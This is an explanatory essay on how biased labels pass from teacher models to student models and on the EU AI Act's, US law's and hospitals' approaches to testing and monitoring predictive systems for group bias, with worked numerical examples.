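A developer with several possible teachers would naturally choose the most accurate. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that this can be the wrong choice, because a student does not absorb all of its teacher's mistakes. In their main case, the student's average squared error is

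$$A+\lVert Pe\rVert^2.$$

Here $e$ is the teacher's error, and $P$ keeps only the part of $e$ that the student's features can represent. $A$ is the error the student would make even with correct labels. The teacher's squared error is $\lVert e\rVert^2$, which also includes the part the student filters out.

In their example, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in both of two worlds, but a student trained on their labels has an error of 3 in one world and 6 in the other. This could happen if $A$ were 2 and the teachers' error were made up of parts of 4 and 1. A student that absorbed only the smaller part would have an error of 2 + 1 = 3, and one that absorbed only the larger part would have an error of 2 + 4 = 6.

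Li and Cai's result suggests why a group bias could survive this kind of training, though they do not study fairness. Suppose one teacher makes large mistakes with no pattern the student can detect, and another makes small mistakes that always go against people from certain neighborhoods. The second teacher is more accurate, but a student whose inputs include the neighborhood can filter out the first teacher's mistakes and will learn the second teacher's bias in full.

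Unlimited unlabelled data cannot show which teacher to trust. Li and Cai prove this with an example built from three coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each worth $+1$ or $-1$. The student can see $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. The two teachers answer

$$g_1=2u+z+v\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_2=-2u+z-v.$$

The two worlds differ only in the true answer, which is $\tfrac12u+v$ in one and the exact opposite in the other. Both teachers give the same answers in both worlds, and so do students trained on them.

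| Average squared error | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of teacher 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Teacher 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of teacher 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

The teacher that is better in one world is worse in the other. The best mixture gives the better teacher a weight of 5/8 and the worse one 3/8, so the best weights are also reversed between the two worlds. Without correct labels, no method can reliably identify which world applies.

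Methods that try to do without correct labels could have the same problem. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes one that searches for labels that are consistent with one another. Checking for consistency can expose careless mistakes, but labels that always undervalue one group may be perfectly consistent. The paper also describes training on easy cases, whose answers people can check, in the hope that the model will then do better on hard ones. This method uses some correct answers, but the easy cases may come mainly from the group with better records.

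The number of correct labels needed may be small. Li and Cai show that it depends on how many unknown quantities about the teachers must be estimated, not on the size of the student. Choosing a mixture of five teachers, for example, requires estimating at most four. The proofs cover students whose predictions change in direct proportion to the labels, such as a simple final layer on a fixed model, but not retraining an entire language model, where a student could absorb mistakes in more complicated ways.

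Correct labels can also help filter a teacher's output. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict from a teacher's internal activity whether the teacher's answer is right, then discards the labels that the network rates as unreliable. In tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and decision making, students trained on the remaining labels matched and sometimes surpassed students trained on correct labels. The network is trained on correct labels for other data. If those labels were biased against a group, the network could learn to rate the teacher's biased answers as reliable and its accurate ones as unreliable.

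Checking the finished student for a gap between groups takes more correct labels than choosing a teacher. Suppose the student misses 20% of the patients who need care in one group and 30% in the other. To measure that 10-point difference with a margin of error of 10 points, a hospital would need about 140 patients from each group who actually need care. If 30% of patients need care, specialists would have to examine roughly 470 people from each group, or about 940 in all, nearly twice the 500 diagnoses used to train the teacher.

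## Legal duties and actual practice in checking for bias

Outside researchers, journalists and lawyers uncovered most of the biases in the earlier cases. The European Union's AI Act will require companies to check high-risk systems for bias themselves, both before selling them and while customers use them. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. The US federal government, by contrast, has told its agencies to stop prioritizing one of the main legal tools against unintended discrimination.

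### Which systems count as high-risk

The AI Act became law in 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. The Act places most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer, such as a hospital or bank that uses the system, has fewer duties. The Act covers an American company if people in the EU use its system's output (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

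The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. The table lists the main high-risk uses in medicine, finance and justice from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*.

| Field | High-risk uses |
|---|---|
| Health | Deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services; sorting emergency calls; emergency patient triage |
| Credit | Judging a person's creditworthiness or setting a credit score, except to detect fraud |
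| Insurance | Assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance |
| Criminal justice | Predicting whether someone will offend or reoffend; judging the reliability of evidence; helping courts interpret facts and apply the law; identifying people remotely by their faces |

AI in medical devices can also be high-risk, under a separate part of the Act on regulated products.

Some systems like those in the earlier cases could fall outside the list. A tool such as nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care, does not price insurance, and it does not clearly assess insurance risk either. It would be easier to classify as high-risk if an insurer used it on behalf of a public authority, because the list covers decisions to reduce or withdraw public healthcare. A public health service that used a risk score to decide who was eligible for extra care would probably be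 covered, but a private hospital that did the same might not be.

Software that predicts where crime will happen also seems to fall outside the high-risk category. Under European Commission guidance, the high-risk list's entry on potential victims of crime does not cover location-based predictions, and they count as predictions about offenders only if they concern specific people. PredPol's maps would therefore probably not be high-risk, although place-based policing is the standard example of a feedback loop.

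According to Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a listed system can lose its high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow task. This exception excludes systems that profile people, so it would not cover a credit score.

### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

The Act bans a few uses, including predicting whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their behavior from their age, address and income.

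The word "solely" makes the ban narrow. A score like COMPAS, which also uses criminal history and goes to a judge who knows the facts of the case, would probably be high-risk but legal. The ban also does not address biased labels. A developer could satisfy it by adding past arrests to the inputs, even if police had arrested members of one group disproportionately.

The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under the Act's bans. This is weak evidence about whether companies were complying, because the rules for enforcing the bans did not apply until August 2, 2026, according to a European Commission review.

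### Examining the training data

The European Commission's *Article 10* sets out the Act's main duties on data. Providers must manage how they collect and label data, and state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". They must also identify gaps in the data, examine the data for biases likely to harm people's health or rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. An introductory passage of the Act, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, applies this standard to "the labels" as well.

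The duty to state assumptions would have required the developer of the hospital risk score to write down that it used medical spending as a proxy for illness. A reviewer could then have asked whether equally ill patients cost the same. The duty to identify gaps would require a lender to consider the applicants it had refused, because nobody could observe whether they would have repaid.

But a provider could still read Article 10 too narrowly. The hospital's billing records may have recorded spending almost without error, and they covered both Black and White patients. They were wrong only as a measure of illness. A provider that described its product as predicting cost could argue that its data were accurate for that purpose, even if hospitals used the score to find the sickest patients. The Act also doesn't limit how large a gap between groups may be, so two providers could find the same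 gap and disagree about whether to correct it.

Checking for bias often requires sensitive data, such as ethnicity, that European privacy law restricts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be good enough. Providers must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them secure and delete them when the work is done.

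The amendment gives deployers the same permission, so a bank could check a purchased credit score for ethnic bias among its own customers. It does not require the bank to do so. It also forbids giving other parties the sensitive data or access to it, which could make it harder to hire an independent auditor.

### Human oversight and feedback loops

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

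Awareness may not be enough to protect people from an algorithm's bias. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people learned an algorithm's bias without realizing how much it had influenced them. An insurance employee may have the authority to override a prediction but little reason to do so if managers expect every patient's stay to end on the predicted day.

For remote face recognition, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider this disproportionate. The rule would not necessarily have prevented Robert Williams's arrest because, unlike Detroit's settlement, it does not require evidence from another source.

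Article 15 covers feedback loops in systems that "continue to learn" after sale. According to Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the current text, these systems must be built to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of biased outputs influencing future inputs. A lender's model that updated itself every night on new repayments would clearly be covered. A model that stayed fixed for a year until its developer replaced it with a retrained version might not be, although the same loop could develop. Article 10 partly fills this gap by requiring special attention to data influenced by earlier outputs during the bias examination.

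### Monitoring after sale

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyze data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, and to use them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The data can come from deployers or other sources, but law-enforcement agencies that deploy a system do not have to share sensitive operational data. This exemption may protect investigations, but it could also leave the provider of a reoffending score without the records it needs to find bias.

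Deployers must also monitor how the system works, tell the provider about risks and assign competent staff to oversee the system. If they control the input data, they must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months and to tell people when the system helps make a decision about them.

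Six months is too short to observe many outcomes. A student may not default until years after receiving a loan, and COMPAS predicts new offenses over two years. A deployer that deleted its logs after the six-month minimum could not compare the predictions with what happened. Massachusetts's settlement with Earnest is stricter on this point because it covers records of later defaults.

### Start dates and the argument over delay

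The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the uses in the table above, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The July amendment moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Article 72 was not postponed, but it has little practical effect until those dates because providers must monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet apply.

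The EU says it delayed the rules because companies lack technical standards for how to comply, and many countries have been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, which covers how providers manage quality.

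This is a reasonable argument for delaying duties that depend on detailed technical tests, since companies might otherwise pay for one method and then have to switch to another. It is less convincing for basic checks, because a provider does not need a European standard to compare its system's error rates for men and women or to ask what its training labels measure.

Critics also disagree about what the amendment should have changed. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The European Parliament had proposed a much larger change to the rules for regulated products, but a paper from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member governments, objected that this would largely exempt sectors such as medical devices from the high-risk rules. In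 the end, only machinery moved to the lighter regime, although the Commission can limit particular duties where other product laws protect people equally well.

The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. The Act's high-risk duties will not apply to a system that was on the market before they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. The provider can also keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, but private lenders and insurers have no such deadline. A bank could therefore keep using a credit score first sold in November 2027 for as long as its design does not change significantly.

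This could also discourage providers from correcting bias. If replacing a biased label counted as a significant change, a provider that did so would have to meet all the high-risk requirements, while one that left the bias alone would not.

### Disparate impact and Colorado's law in the United States

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. Its main tool against unintended bias has been disparate-impact liability, which does not require proof that a lender or employer meant to discriminate. This is important for predictive models, which can produce a large racial gap without using race and without anyone intending it.

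In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order directs federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to review existing rules and lawsuits. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changing its credit discrimination rules to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. The change was still a proposal at the end of 2025.

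Supporters of the order argue that groups can have different results for reasons other than discrimination, and that companies afraid of being sued will use racial quotas to equalize their results. The Bureau also argued that the credit law's text refers to discrimination and not to effects. These arguments have some merit. A lender could close a gap in approvals by setting a lower standard for one group, which would be unfair to other applicants and could leave some borrowers with loans they cannot repay.

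Opponents reply that intentional discrimination is very hard to prove when software makes the decision. The hospital score supports their argument, since its developer had a plausible business reason to predict cost and did not use race. The case also shows that a disparity can be reduced without quotas. Changing what the score was trained to predict removed most of the bias without setting a target for how many Black patients should qualify.

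An executive order cannot repeal a law passed by Congress, and states can still act. Massachusetts announced its settlement with Earnest less than three months after the order. But a lender that expects no federal investigation has less reason to look for disparities it might then have to explain.

Colorado came closest to the European approach. Its 2024 AI law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including those about lending, insurance and healthcare. Deployers would have to assess their systems regularly, tell people about unfavorable decisions and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. Supporters saw this as a way to help people contest decisions they could not otherwise see. Businesses objected to the cost, and Governor Jared Polis, who signed the law, criticized it for regulating results regardless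 of intent. In August 2025 lawmakers postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026, so they could revise it in another session.

### How many institutions test for bias

The best-known figures on actual practice come from a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals, which Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those that did, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

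Most hospitals that used predictive models got at least some of them from the company that supplied their electronic records. A supplier may have tested its model thoroughly elsewhere, but a hospital with different patients or record-keeping could get different results. Hospitals with higher profit margins, and those that developed their own models, were more likely to test models locally. Patients at hospitals with less money may therefore have less protection, even when the software is the same.

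The 44% figure may overstate how much useful testing took place. Hospitals reported their own testing, and a test for bias could range from comparing selection rates to examining patients. If a hospital had checked whether the cost-based risk score predicted cost equally well for each race, it would have found almost no bias and could truthfully have reported that it had tested for it.

The evidence on insurers and lenders is thinner. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners reported in May 2025 that 84% of the 93 health insurers it surveyed used AI or machine learning, but that figure does not measure how well they test it. Among lenders, one documented case is Earnest, which had not tested its models for disparate impact, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General.

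### What monitoring has to measure

A useful monitoring program starts by comparing what happened to people in each group, not only what the system predicted. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide whom to examine for a disease. Groups A and B have 10,000 patients each. In each group, the model flags 1,000 patients, and doctors find that 600 of them are ill. Both groups have the same flag rate and the same share of correct flags, so the hospital's routine figures show no bias.

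Those figures cover only the patients the model flagged, so the hospital examines a random sample of 300 unflagged patients from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged patients who are ill | 600 | 600 |
| Unflagged patients examined | 300 | 300 |
| Ill patients found in that sample | 6 (2%) | 24 (8%) |
| Estimated ill patients missed, out of 9,000 unflagged | 180 | 720 |
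| Estimated false negative rate | 23% | 55% |

If $f$ is the share of patients flagged, $c$ the share of flagged patients who are ill and $m$ the share of unflagged patients who are ill, the false negative rate is

$$\frac{(1-f)\,m}{(1-f)\,m+f\,c}.$$

The hospital already knows $f$ and $c$, but it can estimate $m$ only from the random sample. The sample is small, so the two rates are rough estimates, but the 6-point difference between 2% and 8% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. To find this difference, the hospital carried out 600 examinations in addition to the 2,000 it was already doing.

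The program also has to measure how accurate the labels are. Experts can reassess a random sample of cases without seeing the model's output or the original label, and the hospital can then compare how often the labels were wrong in each group. An overall error rate of 5% could hide a rate of 2% in one group and 20% in a smaller one.

The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyze cases where staff overrule a model, and to use patterns in these overrides to improve the system. Counting overrides is not enough, because if staff almost never overrule a model, it may be very accurate, or they may have stopped checking. An institution also has to know whether the overrides were right and whether staff make them more readily for one group, as Kentucky judges did with bail recommendations.

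All of these measures have to be repeated, since patients, record-keeping and staff behavior change. But repeated measurements can mislead if the system has influenced the labels. In the hospital example at the start, the model's flags matched the records 80% of the time in both groups. Suppose staff begin to enter the flag as the diagnosis in half of all cases. The match rises to 90% in both groups, although the model is unchanged and still right about true need only 80% of the time in A and 70% in B. A manager watching the monthly figures would think the model had improved.

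This is why a monitoring program needs some labels that the system did not influence. The program can keep using the ordinary records, which are cheaper and far more numerous, because a small, regularly renewed random sample of these labels is enough to show whether the records can still be trusted.

### How the AI Act measures up

The table compares these needs with the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

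| What to measure | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes by group | Providers examine data for bias and, "when appropriate", report performance for particular groups | How large a gap is acceptable; whether deployers test on their own population |
| Label quality | Providers state what the data are meant to measure and address gaps | Whether anyone checks the labels against independent evidence |
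| Overrides | Staff can overrule the system | Whether anyone counts overrides or checks if they were right |
| Change over time | Providers monitor performance throughout the system's life | How to follow outcomes that appear after deployers have deleted their logs |
| Labels the system did not influence | Providers limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning | Whether they must collect any such labels |

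The Act covers most of the right subjects. It requires providers to state what their data measure, which addresses the mistake behind the hospital score. Its main weakness is that a provider could do much of the required work using only its existing records. In the example above, those records would show identical results for the two groups.

Later guidance could correct this without a new law. Providers must test their systems against measures and thresholds they set in advance, and the missing standards could specify false negative rates by group, estimated from a random sample. The Commission also has to publish a template for monitoring plans by September 2, 2027, and could use it to ask providers how they check their labels, how they count overrides and which of their outcome data the system could not have affected.
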